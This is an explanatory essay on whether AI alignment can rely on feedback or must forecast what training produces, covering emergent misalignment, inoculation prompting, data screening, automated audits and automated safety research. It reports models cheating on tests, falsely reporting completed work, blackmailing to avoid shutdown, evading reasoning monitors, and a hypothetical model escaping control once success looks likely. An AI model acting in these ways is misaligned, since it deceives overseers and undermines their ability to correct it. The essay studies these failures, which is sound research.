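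Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, may have no feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. The direct test of whether a method works on a superintelligent system is to build one and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe alternative is to ask people whether the research looks right, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement of such work is systematically flawed. Griffin therefore worries that AI agents will speed up AI capabilities research much more than safety research.

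*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a medieval lord who watches an enemy prepare gunpowder, which nobody in the lord's country has seen before. One AI adviser says that the powder will explode, and another says that the preparation is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge their arguments, and testing their claims would mean mixing explosives at home on the instructions of an adviser who may not be friendly.

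The lord can, however, test the powder by lighting a pinch of it from a distance, because a pinch and a barrel burn for the same reason. Developers have similar small-scale tests for AI, such as sandboxes and models with planted flaws. They also got direct feedback when GPT-4o flattered its users, and the harm was tolerable. Griffin's argument depends on whether results like these carry over to systems far more capable than people, which Griffin names as one of the main points of disagreement.

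A commenter on the note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as releases become more frequent. Smaller gaps make it more likely that each model resembles the last one tested, but behaviour can change suddenly even when ability grows smoothly. Suppose a misaligned model would try to escape its developers' control only if its chance of success were above 90%. As successive versions improved from 50% to 89%, none would try, and the developers would collect a long record of good behaviour. A slightly more capable version, with a chance above 90%, would then try to escape. Smooth progress therefore helps only if developers can also detect this disposition before a model acts on it.

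### When no single decision matters much

Christiano has proposed first studying the problem without this danger. In the *low-stakes* setting, overseers care about an AI system's average behaviour over long periods and very little about any small number of its decisions. The system must also be unable to seize resources or corrupt its own training before its developers can respond. If it behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, developers add the new cases to its training data and it improves before the mistakes do much harm, so they don't have to predict every situation.

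Christiano's goal is for a system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be no more than roughly ρk√T. Here T is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the largest difference any one of them can make, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the developers can use a decision's results in training. If ρ and k are both 1, the limit is about 100 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and about 1,000 units over a million decisions, or 0.001 per decision. If retraining lags by 100 decisions, the limit over a million decisions rises to about 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision.

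Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for a simple class of learning problems. That class doesn't include neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. His argument means developers don't have to anticipate new situations, but it assumes they can provide an accurate error signal for each decision.

That assumption matters a great deal when small errors add up. Suppose an AI system manages a charity's investments, and each decision loses 0.01% of the remaining fund. If the trustees notice and retrain the system after 100 decisions, they have lost about 1%. If they notice after 5,000, they have lost 39%, and after 10,000 they have lost 63%. Yet each decision was low-stakes by any ordinary standard. Christiano accepts that an AI system could cause enormous harm in this way if people didn't understand what it was doing, even with safeguards that made every large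 change slow. Leaded petrol followed the same pattern, since each tankful did almost no harm and the evidence took decades to arrive.

The setting doesn't apply when one act can do permanent damage. Suppose each decision the system makes has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out the whole fund. Its average performance would look excellent, but over a million decisions it would have about a 63% chance of losing everything, and later training would not bring the money back. In the formula, ρ is then the value of the entire fund, so the bound allows a loss larger than the fund itself and guarantees nothing.

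Christiano treats preventing such catastrophes as a separate problem. He suggests using simulations to avoid obvious mistakes in rare, high-stakes decisions, but doubts that anyone really knows how to handle such decisions. Developers can sometimes turn a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. For example, if the charity's bank holds every large transfer for 30 days, the trustees can cancel a disastrous one, as long as they recognise it in time and the AI system can't get around the hold.

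## Predicting what a training run will produce

Developers who can't safely wait for an error have to predict it. They need to forecast how a training run will change the model, then adjust the data, the scoring or the training method to prevent the unwanted changes. This is feedforward control, like the switch on the window frame.

### The error that a forecast leaves behind

Feedforward does not correct mistakes in the forecast, and the resulting error grows with the disturbance. If the switch always adds 20% too little heat, the room ends up 1 degree short when an open window cools it by 5 degrees, and 2 degrees short when a cold wind cools it by 10. A forecast in the wrong direction is worse than none. If the occupants expected the open window to let in warm air and turned the heater down by 5 degrees, the room would end up 10 degrees short instead of 5.

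Feedback can reduce the error that the switch leaves. The proportional controller with k = 4 cuts any disturbance to a fifth of its size, so if the switch has made up for all but 1 degree, the room ends up 0.2 degrees too cold.

Engineers who can't measure the remainder can add a margin. If a plant in the room dies below 18 degrees, and the occupants' forecasts are never off by more than 2 degrees, the occupants can aim for 20 and the plant will survive. This works without a thermometer in the room, as long as they know how wrong their forecasts can be.

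Developers of language models can use both forecasts and feedback for most errors. For an error they can't observe, they have only the forecast and the margin, so the forecast's accuracy matters a great deal.

### One-shotting alignment

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses "one-shotting alignment" to mean creating a training setup that developers are confident won't produce a misaligned model, even if they can't reliably evaluate whether it has worked. The setup can include plenty of feedback, such as from AI models that oversee the training. When developers can't reliably check the final model, Hubinger expects the strongest evidence to come from testing the setup beforehand on model organisms. Hubinger also calls for a science of generalisation that predicts when training will produce aligned or misaligned behaviour.

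Hubinger also wants "as much of a buffer as we possibly can" around the training goal. Any complex training process will push the model in some bad directions, so developers should make the pushes in good directions as strong and consistent as possible. One way is to teach the model in detail what an aligned AI is like. In an earlier auditing experiment, researchers trained a model on documents describing an AI that exploits flaws in its reward, and then trained it to show some of the traits in the description. The model picked up the other traits as well. If good traits spread in the same way, developers could train the ones that are easy to oversee, and the model would pick up the rest without direct training.

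In an essay on controlling the motivations of AI systems, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A model trained and tested in situations where misbehaviour would be safe also needs to behave well where misbehaviour would be catastrophic. People sometimes succeed at this kind of generalization. Engineers landed astronauts on the moon at the first attempt, and most of us are confident that our best friend wouldn't kill us, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity to do so.

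Carlsmith thinks researchers are much better placed to study AI systems than psychologists are to study people. They can put the same model in a huge number of safe situations, vary one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after every change to the training. With enough of this data, they hope to develop theories that also predict behaviour in dangerous situations. Carlsmith says nobody currently knows which flaws in a training signal lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour.

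Hubinger's forecasts show how long such predictions can take to test. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from scaling up pretraining alone at 5–10%. By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models trained only to predict text still acted as predictors. Hubinger gave the highest probability, 20–25%, to misalignment from reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world. In late 2025 developers had done too little of that training to test the forecast.

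### A side effect that nobody forecast

Betley, Tan and colleagues accidentally discovered one of the best-known results about how training generalises, which they described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code for a different project, and when they asked the trained model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes a model trained on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. Predictably, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting a hitman to someone fed up with their husband.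 The original model never gave such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can also behave badly on tasks unrelated to coding, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. A developer who reviewed the data before training could have foreseen the insecure code, but would probably have missed the bad behavior on other tasks.

The explanations came after the effect was found. Training on the same insecure code did not produce the effect on ordinary tests when the user in the examples had a good reason to ask for it, such as teaching a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention the answers seem to reveal, as well as their content. They also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, which counts against the popular explanation that it depends on post-training.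 They concluded that the field needs a mature science that can predict such effects.

Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning became misaligned in other ways too. Golechha, Black and Bloom later repeated the experiment at AISI with open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one set of runs, two Olmo models that learned to cheat had overall misalignment scores of about 6% to 13%, mostly because of a single test about framing a colleague, on which one run scored 65%. In another set, a larger model became significantly less misaligned. Knowing that a model will learn to cheat is therefore some reason to expect wider misalignment, but not enough to predict how much or in which situations.

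### Screening the training data

Developers can remove examples that are likely to make a model worse before training on them. One method for finding these examples uses *persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. To screen an example, researchers measure how far the training answer points in one of these directions, then subtract the same measurement for the answer the model would have given by itself. Training on an answer that scores 7 for "evil" should push the model towards that trait if the model's own answer scores 2, but should change little if its own answer also scores 7.

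In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this and a faster version that skips the subtraction. They trained a small base model on a public collection of conversations written by people, a few per cent of which were toxic.

| Training data | "Evil" score (0 to 100) | Score for following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All the conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
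| The 5% that the faster version rated safest | 0.8 | 67 |

Screening prevented about five-sixths of the rise in the "evil" score without making the model less capable. Some of that improvement may have come from training on less data, and all the scores were low. The screening also depended on the bad data resembling the trait. When Kowal and colleagues tried it on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which look nothing like evil behaviour, the faster version sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. Emergent misalignment was likewise a surprise because the data did not resemble the behaviour it produced.

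In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a model would give a biased answer after training. Their training data gives a model a bias without mentioning its subject, so neither people nor a language model reading the data could spot the problem. Their method averages the model's activations over the training examples, adds a multiple of that average to the activations of the untrained model, and counts how often the altered model gives the biased answer. This takes about a fifth of the computing time of training. The table shows how often the open model Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

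| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were fairly good. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise of 12.6 points and the actual rise was 89, so a developer who compensated for the forecast would have left 86% of the bias in place. For New York, the forecast was in the wrong direction, and compensating for it would have made the error slightly larger. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, while a developer with a new dataset wouldn't know which multiple to use.

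*Influence functions* estimate how a model's behaviour would change if developers gave one training example slightly more or less weight. Roughly, they compare the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights with the direction that would increase the behaviour, correcting for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If the two directions agree, the example makes the behaviour more likely.

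*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to predict which pieces of bad career advice contribute most to emergent misalignment, then retrained the model to check. Training on all the advice made 45% of the model's answers to the test questions misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice hardly changed the rate. Removing the fifth with the highest scores reduced it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

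The scores thus identified which examples matter more, but removing the worst fifth still left a badly misaligned model. Scores calculated on one model also worked less well for choosing another model's data. The main limitation for forecasting is that Paulo and colleagues needed answers from an already misaligned model to calculate the scores. Their method can therefore predict the result of repeating a run with different data, but only after somebody has noticed the misalignment in the first run.

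### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

Developers may want to keep data that has a bad side effect, because it also teaches something useful. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate this with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often learns to use capitals, but answers in English once the instruction is gone. The instruction already prompts the model to answer in Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

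The same technique works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it, one of them insecure code. The models trained on this data still learned the narrow task, but they gave almost no misaligned answers when tested without the instruction.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for predicting which instructions will work: an instruction that brings out the bad behaviour before training will be good at preventing it from spreading during training. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly instructions brought out the behaviour and how well they prevented it was 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90, which accounts for between about a third and about four-fifths of the variation in results. Developers can test the instructions before they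 train anything, but three instructions that strongly brought out sycophancy were poor at preventing it.

Later tests found misalignment that the earlier ones had missed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave models questions that resembled the training data in some way. In one experiment, they trained models to act like Hitler when a question specified a certain answer format. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format, while most inoculated models almost never did. But when the researchers put the inoculating instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. Even the harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates of up to 90% in some copies of the model and 0% in others, although the copies differed only in the random choices made during training.

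Diluting bad data with good data had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looked almost perfectly aligned on ordinary questions. When the instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods are worth using, since they often make misalignment rarer even when the cue is present. But a developer who predicted that the methods would remove the misalignment, and checked with the ordinary questions, would have wrongly concluded that the prediction was correct.

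Moving the inoculation to an earlier stage of training doesn't avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculating instructions contained an invented word. Using that word in a later instruction raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on other questions. Instructions that negated the original often had a similar effect.

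Researchers have made some progress in predicting which cues will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's activations after a new instruction with its activations in the inoculated training examples. The behaviour tends to return more strongly when the activations are more similar, and their similarity predicts this better than similarity in wording or meaning. The experiments covered two behaviours in one family of models. A developer could use the method to choose which instructions to test, but would need to know which behaviour to look for.

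### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a prediction about pretraining, a much earlier stage. Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model may draw on it when playing the part of an AI assistant. If so, adding stories of misaligned AI should make a model behave worse, and adding stories of well-behaved AI should make it behave better. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They tested each model on two sets of scenarios, thousands in all, and measured how often it chose a misaligned option over an aligned one. The added text made up about 1% of the data and described situations like those in the first set but not the second.

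| Change to the pretraining data | Scenarios like the added text | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The prediction about good examples was clearly right, and the effect carried over to scenarios that the added text didn't cover. The prediction about bad examples was right for one set of scenarios and wrong for the other. It failed altogether after post-training, when the model that had read extra stories about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option less often than the model with unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

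The benefit of the good examples lasted through identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unchanged data chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples. This is probably the best evidence so far that developers can build the kind of buffer Hubinger wants. However, it comes from small models choosing between two written options, and a model that chooses the right option there may act differently when it has a task to finish.

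### Training on weaker supervision

Forecasting also matters when developers have no good training signal for the task they care about. They can train on imperfect labels, or on an easier task, and hope the model will generalise to what they want. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied an example called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weak model represents human overseers, and the strong model represents an AI system that can do things humans can't reliably judge.

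The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true answers − weak model).

Suppose the weak model judges 60% of programs correctly, and the strong model would reach 90% if developers trained it on the true answers. If the strong model reaches 81% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points between them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 70%. A strong model that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of zero.

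A strong model can have a high PGR and still make the errors that overseers most need to avoid. In the example, suppose 21 points of the gap come from careless slips and 9 come from a security flaw that the weak model never recognises. The strong model may learn to ignore the slips because they follow no pattern, but it may learn to miss the flaw as if that were part of the task, because the weak model always misses it. It would then recover 70% of the gap without correcting any of the systematic errors.

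AI agents now do part of this research. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Wen and others as an example of agents optimising against PGR, a measure used in alignment research. The task is convenient to automate because researchers who hold the true answers can score every method an agent tries. Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents designing the measures as well, because a subtle flaw in a measure would affect all later research that optimises for it.

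Developers also can't use PGR to measure how well a method works on a task where nobody has the true answers. They would have to assume that results generalise, for example by predicting that a method which recovered 70% of the gap on programs will do about as well at judging whether a safety argument is sound.

### Checking a forecast without the answers

Bowkis and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of a *true task*, which developers want an AI agent to perform, and a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train for. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that gets good at the proxy may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do, which could help it design a good experiment. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty,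 the agent may have learned only to predict their results.

Developers can't directly check whether training on a proxy carried over to the agent's experiments. They would have to judge those experiments, and they chose the proxy because they couldn't do that reliably.

Models already write well, but this tells us little about how they will perform on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Some people hope that reinforcement learning on a growing range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good performance on uncheckable ones, and they cite writing as an example because it has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train for it with ordinary human feedback.

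They see two possible solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough, through theory and experiments, to predict from the proxy how an agent will perform on the true task. That would require forecasts far more dependable than the ones for Reagan and New York, and researchers could test the theory only on tasks where they can tell good work from bad. The other is to get better at judging performance on the true task, for instance with scalable oversight.

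Bowkis and colleagues note that a proxy could save effort even if overseers could judge the true task. Suppose a team of experts needs a week to judge one experiment reliably. Nobody could train an agent on 100,000 such judgements, but developers could train it on the proxy and have the experts judge 50 of its experiments to see whether the training had carried over to the true task.

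## Must oversight rely on anticipation? The argument, premise by premise

Forecasts of what training will do are often badly wrong, so developers have good reason to rely on feedback wherever they can get it. The argument that they can't always get it has four premises:

1. Feedback corrects only errors that affect a measurement.
2. Some of the most serious errors affect no measurement that is available safely and in time.
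3. Substitute measures fail once developers optimise for them.
4. Some errors do permanent damage.

If all four premises are true, the argument goes, oversight must rely on prediction. Developers would have to work out in advance which kinds of training would produce these errors, and avoid them.

### What the premises support

The claim that feedback corrects only measured errors is nearly true by definition. One exception is that training against a visible flaw can also reduce a hidden one, much as the good examples in Tice and colleagues' pretraining data improved models' choices in situations the examples didn't cover. But developers who rely on this effect to reduce a flaw they can't measure are predicting that the two flaws will shrink together, so the exception doesn't strengthen the case for feedback.

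Nobody can prove the claim about missing measurements with an example, because identifying a hidden error in a particular model would require a way to detect it. So the evidence is indirect. Auditors have missed flaws that a red team planted, and some errors, such as a willingness to sabotage a power grid, might become visible only through a disaster. The claim also depends on the tools available, since a better probe or form of debate could make it false for some kinds of error but not others.

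The claim about substitute measures is too strong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising for an imperfect score improved true quality for a while before reducing it, and Kenton and colleagues used a critic to keep an AI judge useful for much longer. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that most substitutes become misleading if developers optimise for them hard enough, and that developers who can't measure the true error don't know when they have reached that point.

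Some damage is permanent. Developers can retrain a model, but they can't revive people it has helped to kill. If all damage were reversible, hidden errors would matter much less, because developers could undo the damage no matter when they found the errors.

The premises show that feedback will fail to correct some serious errors in time. They don't show that prediction will succeed where feedback fails, and developers can still use feedback for other errors. Developers may also be able to tolerate an error that nobody has measured or predicted. The error may fade as training continues, or developers may limit what the model can do, as the charity does by having its bank hold large transfers for 30 days. They can also decide not to train the model.

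### How far its supporters go

Wentworth comes closest to accepting the whole argument. Max Harms, who disagrees, summarises Wentworth's reasons in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*. An AI system may suddenly become much more capable, or behave well to deceive. Training may hide problems, and people may not know what to look for. Tests of whether an AI system has helped people understand something may also reward it for merely persuading them. Harms says Wentworth is sure that gradual improvement with today's methods can't produce a powerful AI that reliably accepts correction.

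Griffin is more tentative in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, writing that alignment research "might" lack safe feedback and that it might be unwise to optimise for research that looks good to people. Griffin leaves open whether anyone can find tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, and thinks the future of automated alignment research depends on the answer.

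Hubinger's case for one-shotting alignment assumes that behaviour will become a poor guide to what advanced models are disposed to do. But Hubinger also hopes that measurements of a model's thinking will keep working. If they do, the premise that errors cannot be measured would be false for at least some errors.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that developers can't safely obtain the true error signal, and that releasing a misaligned system could be catastrophic. They also expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Yet they see two ways forward. One is scalable oversight, which would repair the feedback. Only the other, predicting how training generalises, is a form of anticipation.

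### Steering a car and a rocket

Defenders of feedback start by arguing that planning works badly without it. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2019 what it would take to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without any sensors. Someone could in principle calculate every turn of the wheel beforehand from the exact weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car, but in practice small errors would add up. On a straight road, a car pointing a tenth of a degree off course drifts about 1.7 metres in a kilometre, enough to take it out of its lane, whereas a driver who can see the road corrects the drift without thinking.

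Control theory supports the intuition. Engineers can prove that some feedback controllers will reach their goal safely even when an adversary pushes the system, as long as the adversary's force is limited. Without sensors, any given plan will typically fail under some push.

Shah was arguing against trying to learn human values once, well enough to tell an AI system what to do in every future situation. New technology will change what people want in ways nobody can foresee, so Shah concluded that any proposal for aligning AI needs some way to bring in fresh information about what people want.

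Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a similar case in 2025 about AI systems that keep learning after release or that build improved versions of themselves. Millidge imagines engineers who have never thought of steering a rocket and try to reach Mars by launching it at exactly the right angle. On a straight path of 225 million kilometres, an error of one degree would make the rocket miss by about 4 million kilometres, and Mars is less than 7,000 kilometres across, so the engineers might conclude that nobody will ever reach it. Real spacecraft get there because they correct their course on the way. Millidge thinks some of the pessimism about alignment comes from leaving out feedback in the same way.

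Millidge also thinks AI developers are in some ways better placed than rocket engineers. They have complete access to a model's weights, activations and code, and they can pause after each round of improvement for as long as their tests take. They also may not need to understand the system fully. A thermostat controls a room's temperature with far less computing power than it would take to simulate the room's air currents, so fairly simple overseers might control a much more intelligent system.

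Both comparisons assume a good sensor. The driver can see the lane, and the spacecraft's navigators can measure its position and know where Mars is. Steering doesn't distort those measurements, and tracking the spacecraft doesn't change how it flies. If the driver can't see the lane, steering doesn't work any better just because planning works badly.

A thermostat can work without tracking air currents because its thermometer directly measures the temperature it controls. Access to a model's weights doesn't provide a good sensor by itself, and Millidge accepts that full observability will probably require significant advances in interpretability.

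Shah acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. A driver knows the way to Los Angeles, but people don't fully know what they want from AI. They may also be unable to judge the situations that a far more capable system asks them about, though Shah expects AI tools to help. And a system that acts on its current estimate of what people want has a reason to disable the feedback, because changing the estimate would lead to worse results as measured by the current one.

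The case against planning is still a serious problem for the argument's conclusion. If forecasting errors accumulate over many rounds of training, oversight that relies on prediction will fail too. A reader could accept both everything Shah and Millidge say against planning and the premise about missing measurements, and conclude that neither method is good enough for some systems.

### Measured improvement between models

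In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike uses data to support the case for feedback. The sensor is an automated audit. One AI model tries to make the model under test misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. Another model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this a very imperfect measure, but the best available.

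Leike was worried in early 2025, when the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests and lied, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Audits then showed rapid progress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the company's May models, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Training on some fairly simple data aimed at behaviour like blackmail reduced the measured rate of that behaviour to almost zero.

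Anthropic also checked whether scores were improving only because the models were getting better at recognising audits. While working on Opus 4.5, the team removed a dataset that was causing a lot of evaluation awareness. The final model was much less aware of being tested and also much less misaligned. If awareness had been responsible for the good scores, removing the dataset should have made them worse. This is the right kind of test, but it isn't conclusive, because other changes during training could have masked a drop in scores. Leike's best guess is that awareness played a fairly small part in the improvement.

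Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. But even at 0.8%, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

The measurements may also be getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi says the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. The low cheating rate could therefore partly reflect skill at satisfying graders.

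Leike's evidence is strong for errors that an audit can provoke and a judge can recognise, which is a large and important class. The premise about missing measurements concerns the other errors, and Leike doesn't claim to have solved the problem they pose. Leike writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. When they no longer can, developers will be trying to improve a score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

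### Safety assessments that are wrong without sabotage

Leike's plan for that stage is to have AI agents do alignment research. Developers would need to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligent system themselves. Researchers could still understand the model's work because it would be at a human level in their own field.

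Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan of this kind, in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers release the next agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

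Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibilities that the agents might sabotage this work or fail to find a way to align the next generation. They argue that even honest agents that produce impressive research could lead developers to release a misaligned system by mistake.

Agents trained on flawed human judgement of research will reproduce its flaws. If several studies share an unnoticed assumption, an estimate that combines them can be overconfident.

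People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because some will be unlike anything a human colleague would do. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who had never seen a person do this might not think to check for it. Later agents may also rely on concepts that people can't follow.

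Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily.

Other sciences can tolerate a lot of bad judgement because later results correct it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 changed their minds, and the mistake did no serious harm in the meantime. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned AI system before anyone discovered the mistake.

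Developers can recover part of the missing error signal by scoring their old assessments against what the models later did. This takes little effort and would expose overconfidence about problems that came to light, but not about problems that stayed hidden or that appear only in more capable models.

Leike thinks developers can work around agents' poor judgement by letting them try many ideas, filtering the results, and asking them to repeat the most interesting findings many times. Repetition removes chance errors, but not the errors that every copy of a model makes. A commenter on Leike's post added that research requires judgement throughout, including in deciding what to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't single out the doubtful parts to check.

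### Ten failures that have scores

Much of alignment research doesn't have this problem, because researchers can already measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

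Chen and colleagues took several steps to prevent misleading scores. They used three to five benchmarks for each fault, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that training had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give. A separate monitor read the agents' code and rejected any method that used test data or copied its answers from a stronger model.

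For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers picked for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, reduced the fault in open-ended audits. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. In this study, the claim that substitute measures fail once developers optimise for them therefore held for single benchmarks but not for a varied set, at least with this amount of optimisation.

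The agents' best method also beat the best from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it benefited from luck.

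Anthropic adds that it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because developers who use such a method may well go on to train the model for other things.

Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they explain that this made the work comparatively safe to automate because methods are tested against a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. Their result therefore shows how much alignment research has usable feedback, but it is little evidence about the part that doesn't. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests that agents take the tasks with a number to improve, while people decide which numbers are worth improving. frmsaul considers some questions hard to turn into a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on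 smarter models.

### Comparing research proposals

Agents that take over more of the research will also have to judge which studies are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Models were then shown two proposals at a time and had to pick the one a researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

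With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only just above chance and the other models were not clearly different from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Small differences on 92 pairs mean little, but the rerun gave no sign that progress in other areas had improved this kind of judgement.

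The researchers' disagreement matters more for the argument about feedback. Baig and colleagues report that before any discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when pairs of researchers had discussed the proposals and the one whose preferences were being tested reported strong confidence. It reached 77% when the team also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. The benchmark therefore covers the clearest cases, and developers who trained an agent on unfiltered preferences would be using a very noisy signal.

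Noise is the lesser problem, since more ratings can average it out. Nobody knows whether the proposals the experts preferred would have led to better research. A model that always agreed with the experts would share any mistakes they have in common, as a reward model does.

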